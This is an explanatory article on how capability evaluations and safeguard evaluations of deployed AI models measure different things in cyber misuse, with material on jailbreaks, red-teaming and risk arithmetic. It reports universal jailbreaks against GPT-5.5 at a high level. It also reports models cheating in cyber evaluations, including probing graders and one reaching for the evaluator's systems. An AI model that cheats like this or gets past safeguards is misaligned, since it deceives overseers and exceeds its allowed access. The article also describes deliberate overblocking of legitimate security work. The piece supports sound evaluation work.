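# Universal jailbreaks of deployed AI models: why capability evaluations and deployment safety measure different things

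## What a deployed AI model consists of, and what a jailbreak is

A deployed AI model is one that people outside the company that built it can use through a chat application, a coding tool or a programming interface (API). The companies that build the most capable language models add safeguards, which are any measures that stop or discourage harmful use. A jailbreak is an input, or a way of using the model, that gets help the safeguards are meant to block. Some jailbreaks work for only one request, but developers and testers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one.

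A capability evaluation measures what a model can do without safeguards, while a safeguard evaluation measures how hard it is to get the public product to use that ability. The two results are easy to confuse, and in cybersecurity that mistake became more serious in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

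### One request, and where it can stop

Suppose a user asks Astra for help breaking into a company's network without its permission. The user's request comes after the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer or from a business that has built its own service on the model. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for an earlier family of models, describes a policy in the system prompt on when the model must ask the user to confirm a risky action on a computer.

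The trained model then processes both texts together. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training on text and code adjusts these weights until the model can write, program and reason. Without further training, it would help an intruder about as readily as a network administrator. Refusal training teaches the model to decline requests that the developer's policy forbids, and its effects are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. Astra may therefore refuse a request, which is the safeguard people most often encounter.

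If the model does not decline a request, the product around it can still stop the answer. Classifiers are separate models that label a prompt, an answer or the main model's internal activity as allowed or not. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several classifiers used on the same conversation. Some watch the model's internal activity as it generates an answer and can pause the output. A fast filter picks out conversations on sensitive topics, and a slower reasoning model examines those and blocks content that isn't allowed.

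OpenAI also reviews accounts that cross certain risk thresholds, mostly by machine and sometimes by hand, so an answer that got past the other safeguards can still count against the person who asked for it. OpenAI may then put the account on stricter settings, cut off its access to advanced cyber abilities, or ban it. By contrast, a security professional who has verified their identity can apply for trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. The intruder would presumably fail the vetting, though OpenAI counts stolen trusted accounts among the threats it plans for.

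These outcomes all look much alike to the user, who gets no help in any of them, but they are different obstacles for anyone testing the product. A prompt worded to keep the model from refusing may have no effect on a classifier that checks the model's output.

A developer can also intervene long before a user sends a request, by filtering the training data. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from a governance research group, lists this filtering, along with later training, among the measures that act on the model itself. The idea is that a model cannot pass on what it never learned. Filtering looks more promising for a rare laboratory technique than for hacking, which relies largely on ordinary programming skill. The survey classifies monitoring and access control as part of the deployment, not the model.

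That division matters because one model can be used in more than one product. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 with new safeguards in June 2026 and stated in the launch post that Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Claims about what the model can do therefore apply to both, but what a user can get has to be assessed separately for each product. With open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, users can run the model without the surrounding product, and the developer cannot patch copies it doesn't host. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, notes in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that users of these models can turn off added monitoring and easily remove the trained refusals.

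### What counts as a jailbreak

Definitions of a jailbreak vary. Anthropic describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the California research nonprofit FAR.AI, uses a broader definition that covers any technique that gets past the safeguards, including refusal training, input and output filters, and monitoring. OpenAI's system cards define jailbreaks more narrowly as "adversarial prompts designed to circumvent model refusal training", and their jailbreak scores come from testing the model alone, with the production classifiers switched off.

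A reader of those scores needs to know which sense applies. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement from just before the release, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement in one layer, the model's own refusals. The share of attacks that would fail against the whole product might be higher, because the classifiers would catch some of what the model let through. It might also be lower, because the test prompts were fixed in advance and a real attacker can adjust after each failure. The broad sense is better for assessing public misuse, because a user who gets the model to comply gains nothing if a classifier blocks the answer.

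Getting a model to reveal its system prompt is not a jailbreak in the sense that matters for cyber misuse, and Anthropic does not try to prevent it because it publishes those prompts. Prompt injection is also different. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads while working, such as a web page, and the user is usually the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Some malicious requests don't require a jailbreak at all. UK AISI found that safeguards can cover even a single category of misuse unevenly, so models answered some malicious requests when testers simply asked.

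A jailbreak gives an attacker access to abilities the model already has, without adding to them. How much harm follows depends on uplift, which is how much more the attacker can do with the model than with what they already had. AISI has measured uplift directly in biology. People without scientific training who used leading models to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet.

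Uplift also shrinks as the rest of the world catches up. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe and very widespread software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when (the example assumes) no other tool could, the uplift would have been serious. A model that does the same thing today gives an attacker no uplift, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

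Red-teaming is authorised testing in which people try to defeat a system's safeguards so that the developer can fix the weaknesses. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI had four private organisations attack the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026, and changed its policies and systems in response to what they found. Red-teamers may use the same techniques as criminals, but they have permission and their results go to the developer.

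### Why cyber work is hard to police

The request about the company's network could also come from the company's own security engineer, who wants to find the way in before somebody else does. Her wording might match the intruder's exactly, and the same answer would be useful to both. Cybersecurity is dual-use in this strong sense, because the search for a software flaw is the same whether the person searching means to repair it or exploit it.

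*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a private laboratory that tests models for hacking ability, describes how Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely deployed open-source database system during testing and developed an exploit that ran code on the server. Irregular is reporting the flaws Astra found to the parties responsible. An attacker with the same exploit could have used it to break into any organisation running that database.

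Because the content of a request often doesn't show whether it is legitimate, developers sort cyber work by how much it helps attackers compared with defenders. Anthropic uses four categories for Fable 5. Prohibited uses, such as building ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing (authorised break-ins that check a system's defences) and writing exploits, which are daily work for professionals but also what an attack consists of. Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other tools can already find, and benign use includes debugging and installing patches. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful work in the high-risk group differ in who is doing it and under what authorisation, and a classifier usually cannot determine either from the conversation. For Fable 5, Anthropic therefore aimed to block the whole high-risk category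 until it has better ways of limiting access to people it knows to be acting in good faith, and to block a good deal of low-risk and even harmless work as a safety margin.

That caution hurts defenders. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) points out that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders, and it counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure in its own right. A product that refused every question about software flaws would get a perfect score on a test made only of attacks, but it would be useless to the people repairing those flaws.

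How much cyber capability to allow depends partly on whether models help attackers or defenders more. In July 2026 OpenAI argued that broad access to dual-use cyber abilities was a net benefit because models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking hardened targets unaided. Test results reported in September weakened that premise. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a hardened browser from flaws it had discovered itself, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release, which had protections the first version lacked. The premise still had some support, since Irregular's own tests of Astra found no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI nonetheless limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, and planned to give vetted defenders wider access later.

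### Who runs the tests

Developers do most of the testing and have the most access. OpenAI's internal red team can read the model's reasoning and the exact safeguard policies, which outside attackers can't see. But developers are also testing their own product shortly before they sell it, which is the usual argument for having outsiders test it too.

The UK and US governments have each set up a body that tests AI models. The UK's AISI, founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 leading systems by the end of 2025. It tests models' capabilities with hacking exercises and, separately, tests their safeguards by posing as attackers. The US body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026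 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to evaluations before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that agreements made with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 had been renegotiated and remained in force.

Private evaluators tend to specialise. Irregular's published work on Astra covers what the model can do to software and devices. FAR.AI's leaderboard covers safeguards. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four developers' models and compared what it would cost to break each one. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers both misuse and the strength of safeguards, and by late 2026 it held reports on 78 models.

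None of these outsiders is wholly independent of the companies. Testing before release needs the developer's cooperation, and some findings reach the public only as a summary in the developer's own system card. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests unreleased models for many developers. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, which he co-wrote, says that even when FAR.AI reports a problem, the companies listen but dispute how severe it is and decide alone when to fix it.

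### Two questions

AISI assesses what a model can do separately from what a member of the public can get it to do. When it published hacking results for GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, it stressed that they did not necessarily reflect what ordinary users could obtain, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It examined the model's safeguards in a separate exercise.

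OpenAI gave Astra tasks that call for a proof-of-concept exploit, a small demonstration that a flaw can be exploited. Astra completed 2.4% of them with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the access tier for vetted defenders. The 92% figure is evidence of what the model can do, but it probably understates this because Daybreak Blue keeps some restrictions in place. With the same access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests. The 2.4% figure is poor evidence of what a member of the public could get from the model, because OpenAI designed the tasks to check whether safeguards get in the way of useful defensive work, not to try to defeat the safeguards. Someone with a working jailbreak might get far more than 2.4%. A safeguard evaluation is meant to measure how much more they could get, and how much effort it would take.

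## What a capability evaluation measures

A capability evaluation estimates a model's capability ceiling, the most the model can do on a kind of task when testers remove its refusals and get its best performance. Testers set tasks, give the model whatever might help it, and count the successes. They call the work of bringing out a model's full ability "elicitation." They can't observe the ceiling directly, because there may always be a better tool or a longer run that they didn't try. Two careful teams can report quite different scores for the same model because one put more work into elicitation.

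OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It is a useful example because OpenAI, Irregular and the British and American government institutes all tested it, and the published results are detailed enough for readers to check the arithmetic.

### Elicitation

A model that declines to write an exploit fails the task whether or not it could have written one, so testers have to deal with refusals before they can measure capability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), AISI and CAISI each received a version close to the public release and a reduced-refusal checkpoint, a version trained or configured to decline less. CAISI's experts worked with launch versions and used the reduced-refusal checkpoint when the model refused. Classifiers can also interfere with testing. As a trusted testing partner, AISI can switch off a developer's cyber classifiers, and it has run tests with them off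 and with open internet access, because a capable human attacker would have that access too.

If some refusals remain, testers can correct for them in the scoring, but the result depends on which correction they choose. In one biology test, GPT-6 Astra answered 63% of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly and refused many of the rest. OpenAI also published a score of 90%, which counts every refusal as a correct answer. The difference between the two scores implies 16 refusals. Leaving the refused questions out of the total, as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio does in its own tests, would give about 86%. None of these scores measures how Astra would have done on the questions it refused. The 90% is a cautious upper limit for that test, and using a reduced-refusal checkpoint is better where one exists.

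The result of a capability evaluation depends heavily on the tools the model is given. For its hacking puzzles, OpenAI gives the model a Linux computer with common security tools, and a harness, software that lets the model run commands and read their output. With these, the model can try an exploit and fix it if it fails, rather than only describe an attack.

The last component is the computing budget, which testers usually count in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Testers can spend a large budget on one long attempt, so the model has room to explore and recover from mistakes, or on several separate attempts, so it can start fresh each time. Most tests cap both the tokens per attempt and the number of attempts to limit costs, and these caps have a large effect on the score.

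### Puzzles, ranges and real software

The simplest common test is the capture-the-flag puzzle (CTF), in which the model has to break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag. Grading is easy because the model either produces the flag or doesn't. OpenAI's professional-level puzzles require at least two linked steps of exploitation, and copying a textbook example will not solve them. GPT-5.5 did so well on these puzzles that OpenAI did not run them on GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting of the same model that uses more computing power.

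A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines. The model receives a goal and finds its own way from one machine to the next, so it must plan and keep track of what it has learned over a long run. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Vulnerability research on real software is the closest of these tests to what a serious attacker would want from a model, and the hardest to grade, because the evaluators haven't planted a vulnerability for the model to find. In VulnLMP, OpenAI's version for GPT-5.5, the model spent several days examining widely used, well-protected programs, including browsers, following many lines of investigation in parallel. Many software crashes are no use to an attacker, so OpenAI treated a crash only as a lead and gave credit for security impact only when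 the model's evidence was reproducible and passed a separate check.

All of these tests become less informative as models improve. AISI's collection of shorter tasks includes only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under a tight token limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. These tasks are therefore too easy to measure the limit of the model's ability.

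### How GPT-5.5 did

The April results cover all three kinds of test. OpenAI published AISI's and Irregular's findings alongside its own, with results from the previous model, GPT-5.4, for comparison.

| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, expert-level tasks, one attempt | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| AISI, expert-level tasks, at least one success in five attempts | 71.4% | 90.5% |
| AISI, 32-step network range | not completed | completed in 1 of 10 attempts |
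| OpenAI, 15 range scenarios, at least one success in 16 attempts | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| Irregular, long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 5 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Irregular, same scenarios, average success rate | 9% | 26% |

AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model it had tested on its narrow tasks, but noted that the lead was within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 scored 90.5%, plus or minus 12.9 points, and GPT-5.4 scored 71.4%, plus or minus 19.8, so the two ranges overlap. A set of 21 tasks would produce margins of that size, and solving one more task on such a set would raise the score by almost five points.

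In Irregular's tests of single skills, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 98% of attempts at simulated network attacks and 92% of attempts at finding and exploiting flaws, but only 54% of attempts at evading detection. Each success also cost less than with GPT-5.4, by a factor of 2.7 on the long scenarios. Irregular concluded that the model would significantly help novice and moderately skilled attackers and give even experts some help, but that weak operational security (avoiding detection) would limit its use in real attacks. CAISI's benchmarks put GPT-5.5 ahead of earlier GPT models, but its experts, who tested the model by hand, saw only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from a few months earlier.

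These figures describe the model's ability and not the public product, whose safeguards AISI also got past.

### What one success in ten means

If an attacker can retry, a model that succeeds in only 10% of attempts is likely to succeed at least once in ten. The chance of ten failures in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success is about 65%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody notices the failures, which is realistic on a test range but not at a well-run company.

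The 10% is only an estimate from ten attempts. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, which excludes true rates that would make the observed result very unlikely. If the true rate were 0.25%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 2.5%. If it were about 44%, the chance of at most one success would also be about 2.5%. The interval therefore runs from 0.25% to about 44%, and the chance of at least one success in another ten attempts could be anywhere from 2.5% to nearly 100%.

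In AISI's May results, for example, GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts on the same range, compared with one of ten in OpenAI's April results. A model with a true success rate of 20% would succeed at most once in about 38% of sets of ten attempts, and three or more times in about 32%. Chance alone could explain the difference, so the two figures don't show that the model had improved.

Repeated attempts help less on a mixed set of tasks than this arithmetic suggests. If GPT-5.5 had a 66.7% chance on every expert task, it would solve 99.6% of them within five attempts, but AISI measured 90.5%. This is probably because the model solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, and extra attempts add little on the tasks it almost never solves.

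OpenAI's 93.3% means that GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios, where a pass required one success in 16 attempts. A scenario that the model completes only 10% of the time would still count as a pass about 81% of the time. This scoring suits a test for danger, since an attacker may need to succeed only once, but it is a poor measure of reliability. Irregular reported that GPT-5.5 solved 64% of the long scenarios at least once, but that its average success rate on them was 26%.

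### Why the score is a lower bound

A model's score on a capability evaluation depends partly on how many tokens it is allowed to use. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model that AISI had tested by mid-2026 completed the range The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have scored all of these models at zero, including those that could complete the range with more. AISI recommends that evaluators publish a curve of success against tokens used, and treat a score that is still rising at the cut-off as a lower bound.

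In March 2026 AISI and Irregular each reran some of their private cyber tasks with far larger token budgets than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Going from 25 million tokens to 50 million gains about as much as going from one million to two, but takes 25 times as many additional tokens. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones, so a cap that made little difference two years ago can now lead an evaluation to considerably understate a model's capability.

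The price of repeated attempts would not put off a serious attacker. At the 50-million-token limit, an average attempt cost AISI around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, so ten attempts at a typical task would cost about $100. Testing is expensive mainly because evaluators must repeat many tasks many times to get a precise estimate, while an attacker cares about only one target.

AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those matter most for judging whether a model could carry out an attack alone. AISI also measures ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in expert time, that a model completes with 80% reliability. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million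 to 50 million increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours.

AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit for its long-running trend because, without a cap, the best models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon for them. A fixed cap also lets it compare models released years apart. Using this limit, it estimated in February 2026 that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, so the apparent speed of progress depends partly on the token limit the tester chooses.

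More computing power does not help on every task. On a set of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that more computing power helps when a model can check its own work, which is unusually easy in hacking because an exploit either runs or fails.

For GPT-5.5, AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on the narrow tasks and 100 million on the ranges, and performance was still improving at both limits. The figures in the table are therefore probably lower than the model could achieve, perhaps much lower for the range. OpenAI makes the same point about its own tests, adding that further training or a better harness could reveal new behaviour. A later version of the same model can also score higher. In May, a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and became the first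 model to complete AISI's other range, a simulated industrial control system on which GPT-5.5 had failed.

### How a score can come out too high

An evaluation score is a lower bound on a model's capability only if the successes are real. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations without being prompted to. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task or against its rules, without assuming that the model means to deceive anyone. Models searched the internet for published solutions, attacked machines that weren't the target, and probed the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the flag. In one test, which had no solution because AISI had set it up wrongly, a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems. The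 attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.5 tried to cheat in 11.4% of test runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The main concern is attempts that succeed unnoticed. The institute, AISI, reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result and, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its scores. That is reassuring but not a guarantee. The automated monitor that AISI used to count attempts may miss some, and asking the models isn't a reliable check, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI says that cheating also significantly affected an outside evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a research nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own.

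A model can also score too high by recalling published flaws. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test that asks models to turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published flaw, and used that instead. OpenAI warned that the perfect score might be too high for this reason and built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. On that test, Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, so recall doesn't explain its ability to exploit flaws.

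Without defenders, a score can be accurate for the range and still mislead about real networks. AISI's ranges represent small company networks with no active defences, and the model starts with access already gained. AISI therefore concluded only that GPT-5.5's success may show it can attack a small, weakly defended network from start to finish once it has access. Irregular's evasion tests suggest that defenders would make a difference. Astra succeeded in 52% of attempts at evasion, about the same as GPT-5.5 some months earlier, while its success rate in the other two skills reached 100%. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges.

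The same result can therefore understate a model's capability and overstate the danger to a well-defended company. GPT-5.5 would probably have scored higher on The Last Ones with more tokens and lower against a competent security team.

### High, Critical and the rating of Astra

OpenAI uses these results to place each model on a scale in its Preparedness Framework, a policy it first published in December 2023, and the placement determines what safeguards the model needs. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws. It reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks, at every level of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out a complete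 and novel attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

The evidence on GPT-5.5 fits High quite well. In VulnLMP, the model kept up research for days, reproduced crashes, explained their causes and found credible flaws in hardened software, some of which gave it partial control of the program. It never turned any of these flaws into a complete working attack. OpenAI attributed this mainly to poor judgement in deciding which leads deserved more work and in turning a crash into something an attacker could control. OpenAI concluded that the model was below Critical despite its 93.3% on the ranges, because other evaluations had shown only a limited ability to find and exploit new flaws.

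That conclusion relies on the model's failure, which is weaker evidence than a success would be, because a score is only a lower bound on capability. A better harness might have supplied some of the judgement that GPT-5.5 lacked. OpenAI argues that it tried hard to draw out the capability, running the model for days with large budgets, and that the model still fell well short.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the next major model, also received a High rating, which OpenAI confirmed in August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Later comparisons give an idea of how far Sol was behind Astra. One internal test included 22 challenges on software inspired by what OpenAI uses, mostly programs that read particular file formats. Nearly all the flaws were previously unknown. Sol succeeded on one target and Astra on ten. On Irregular's hardest suite, which uses real software and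 hardware, Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges and Astra solved 86.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and it paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. The decisive evidence came from long tests in which OpenAI's experts could supervise Astra for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra used up to 64 copies of itself as assistants and built the browser attack described earlier. Within 12 hours it also found several previously unknown flaws in the core of a hardened operating system and used one to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

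The rating still required a judgement, and Critical was the more sensible choice, though there was a fair case that Astra fell just short. The first Critical condition refers to "many" hardened systems, and the expert-led tests that OpenAI describes covered a browser and an operating system. In Irregular's tests, no attack succeeded against fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top tier. But GPT-5.5 missed Critical because it could not complete any attack of this kind, whereas Astra completed two without guidance. With more computing power or better tools, Astra would probably have completed more.

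The rating applies to one model, not to a whole generation. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper models that OpenAI released later in September, are both rated High. OpenAI's High rating has no exact equivalent at Anthropic or Google, which set their own thresholds.

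## What a safeguard evaluation measures, and why neither test can stand in for the other

In a safeguard evaluation, testers attack the safeguard stack, meaning all the safeguards around one public product working together. They leave the refusals, classifiers and account checks switched on, and try to get useful answers to a list of requests that the product should not help with.

Testers can report the result in several ways. Effort is the time, money or skill they needed to get past the safeguards. Breadth is how many of the prohibited requests their method worked on, which distinguishes a universal jailbreak from a narrow one. The share blocked is the proportion of attempts the safeguards stopped.

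The share blocked is the easiest of these to measure but also the easiest to misread, because it depends heavily on who is attacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two tests of the same launch version of Fable 5's safeguards. In one, an outside partner sent harmful cyber requests in single messages, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. In the other, AISI's testers found a jailbreak within a few hours that got answers to single-message requests about finding and exploiting software flaws. The partner used attacks that Anthropic could have seen in advance, while AISI's testers could develop a new one, as a determined attacker would.

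### What the testers have to specify

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends a five-step process. The developer begins by stating what the safeguards must achieve. For example, if its usage policy bans using the model for malicious cyberattacks, the safeguards must prevent that use. The developer should also say which attackers the safeguards are meant to stop, since safeguards that stop a curious teenager may not stop a criminal group.

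Next, the developer lists its safeguards. Some stop people who already have access from getting harmful help, and others stop attackers from gaining access at all. AISI adds a third category, maintenance, which keeps the others effective over time. The developer then gathers evidence that the safeguards work, for example from red-teaming, fixed sets of test requests and automated attacks. AISI wants third parties to collect or check this evidence.

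The last two steps are to plan regular retesting and to decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. AISI recommends showing the reasoning to outsiders and publishing it, with sensitive details removed if necessary.

Much of this has no counterpart in a capability evaluation. A tester can score a model on a hacking puzzle without deciding who might misuse it, but a report that the safeguards held means little unless the tester specifies which attackers they held against and for how long. Safeguard results can also go out of date suddenly, because safeguards that held for months can fail on the day somebody posts a new jailbreak online. Capability results age differently, since a model's weights stay the same until the developer changes them, although better elicitation may reveal more capability.

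### AISI's test of GPT-5.5

AISI attacked GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards before the release, in addition to measuring the model's capabilities. According to OpenAI, AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak that produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had given them. It also worked in agentic tasks, where the model carries out many steps with tools. The testers needed six hours of expert work to develop it.

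OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguard stack. AISI could not verify whether the final version was effective, because the version it received had a configuration problem. Other outside red-teamers had also attacked GPT-5.5, and OpenAI reports that the final launch version blocked every high-severity cyber jailbreak that those campaigns had found and verified. This is useful evidence about those attacks, but it doesn't settle whether AISI's attack, or a modified form of it, would still have worked on the released product. OpenAI's internal safety advisers still judged the safeguards sufficient. AISI's principles leave that decision to the developer, but in this case the decision relied on changes that AISI, the most successful known attacker, had been unable to check.

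The six hours also don't measure how useful the answers were to a criminal. A much weaker model behind the same safeguards might have been jailbroken just as fast and produced exploits that didn't run. Conversely, AISI's capability scores for GPT-5.5 would have been the same if the jailbreak had taken six weeks.

### Why one result does not imply the other

Neither test can stand in for the other because they examine different systems, a change to one system can leave the other test's result unchanged, and the risk to the public depends on both.

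A capability test may not show whether a deployed model's safeguards would hold. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, tested GPT-5.5's knowledge of biology with OpenAI's content filters switched off. The model still often refused dangerous requests, but SecureBio had not systematically tried to jailbreak it, and so remained uncertain whether the safeguards would hold against a highly motivated user.

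A developer can retrain a classifier, and so alter what attackers can get from the product, without changing the main model's weights. It can also change the model while keeping roughly the same safeguards, as Anthropic did when it tested Fable 5's safeguards. It put a very similar set around a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and invited the public to attack it for rewards. By 5 June 2026 participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. They found two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one.

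Anthropic had chosen tasks that models of about this strength could usually complete, so that a failed attack would be evidence that the safeguards had worked, not that the model lacked the ability. The substitution isn't exact, because one component reads the model's internal activity and needs separate training for each model. Some changes also affect both results, such as refusal training, which alters the model's weights. But the results can change separately, so it is unsafe to infer one from the other.

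Supporting the remaining premise, that risk depends on both, takes some arithmetic. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how an imaginary developer could combine the two results into one estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Several of the researchers work at AISI, and the paper builds on AISI's five steps.

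The imaginary developer first needs to know what an amateur attacker could do with no safeguards in the way. Experts use capability results to estimate two things:

- p_pre(t), the chance that an attacker who spends time t on the project succeeds with the unrestricted model
- Q, the number of harmful requests the attacker gets through per day

Red-teamers then attack the product. They grade each answer from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unrestricted model's. Their results give E(r), the total time an attacker needs to get past the safeguards for r requests. One equation combines the two sets of results:

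p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_post is the chance of success with safeguards in place. An attacker who faces safeguards makes the same progress as one who doesn't, but is delayed by the time spent evading them.

A made-up example shows why it matters how many requests a jailbreak works for. Suppose an attack needs 100 requests, and an attacker can get through five a day. Without safeguards, that takes 20 days. If every request needs its own jailbreak and each jailbreak takes six hours, the jailbreaks add 600 hours, or 75 eight-hour days, for a total of 95 days. If the attacker spends six hours on a universal jailbreak that works for all 100 requests, the project takes less than 21 days, provided the developer doesn't notice and respond. Many people who would persist for three weeks would presumably give up before three months.

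To estimate risk, the developer averages the chance of success over the different amounts of time that attackers are willing to spend. It multiplies this average by the expected number of attempts a year and the expected damage from each success. It then repeats the calculation for a world in which the model is not available, and subtracts that result from the first to find the risk that the product adds.

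If the unrestricted model barely improves an amateur's chances, the added risk is small however quickly the safeguards fail, but a six-hour universal jailbreak is serious if the model improves those chances a great deal. Neither p_pre nor E(r) can be worked out from the other, so the risk estimate needs both tests.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and it fits cyber misuse less well than it fits some other threats. The method is hard to use where an attacker can do great damage with a few requests or within days, or where there are many routes to harm. A cyberattack can have all of these features. The paper also covers only amateurs with less than $30,000 to spend, which excludes states and well-funded criminal groups. The exact equation may therefore be wrong for hacking, but a better one would still need to include both how much the model helps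 and how hard that help is to get.

### One model in two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so their launch resembles a controlled experiment. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers with the cyber safeguards lifted, and Fable 5 to everyone, with the safeguards on. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead.

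Anthropic measured cyber capability on Mythos 5 with safeguards off. It did not publish capability scores for Fable 5, because the classifiers intervened so consistently that its scores would have been nearly the same as Opus 4.8's. The table compares the three models.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, share of exploitation stages reached | 40% | 78% | safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs |
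| Attempts that produced a full working exploit for flaws in Firefox | 8.8% | 88.4% | not reported |
| Short attack tasks that an automated attacker got the product to complete | 57% | not reported | 5% |

Someone who ran the Firefox test on Fable 5 and took the score as the model's capability ceiling would probably underestimate that ceiling about tenfold, because the score would largely reflect Opus 4.8. The score also wouldn't measure resistance to attack. In the 410 ExploitBench runs, the model was working on the benchmark, and nobody was trying to hide the purpose of the work from the classifiers. A good safeguard needs to flag 99% of undisguised attacks, but that is much easier than stopping disguised ones.

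The last row of the table does involve an attacker, an AI agent that Anthropic built to extract help from each product. Opus 4.8 is far less capable than the model inside Fable 5, yet its default safeguards let through more than ten times as many tasks. Ranking the two products by capability therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by how much help an attacker could extract, and each ranking is correct for what it measures.

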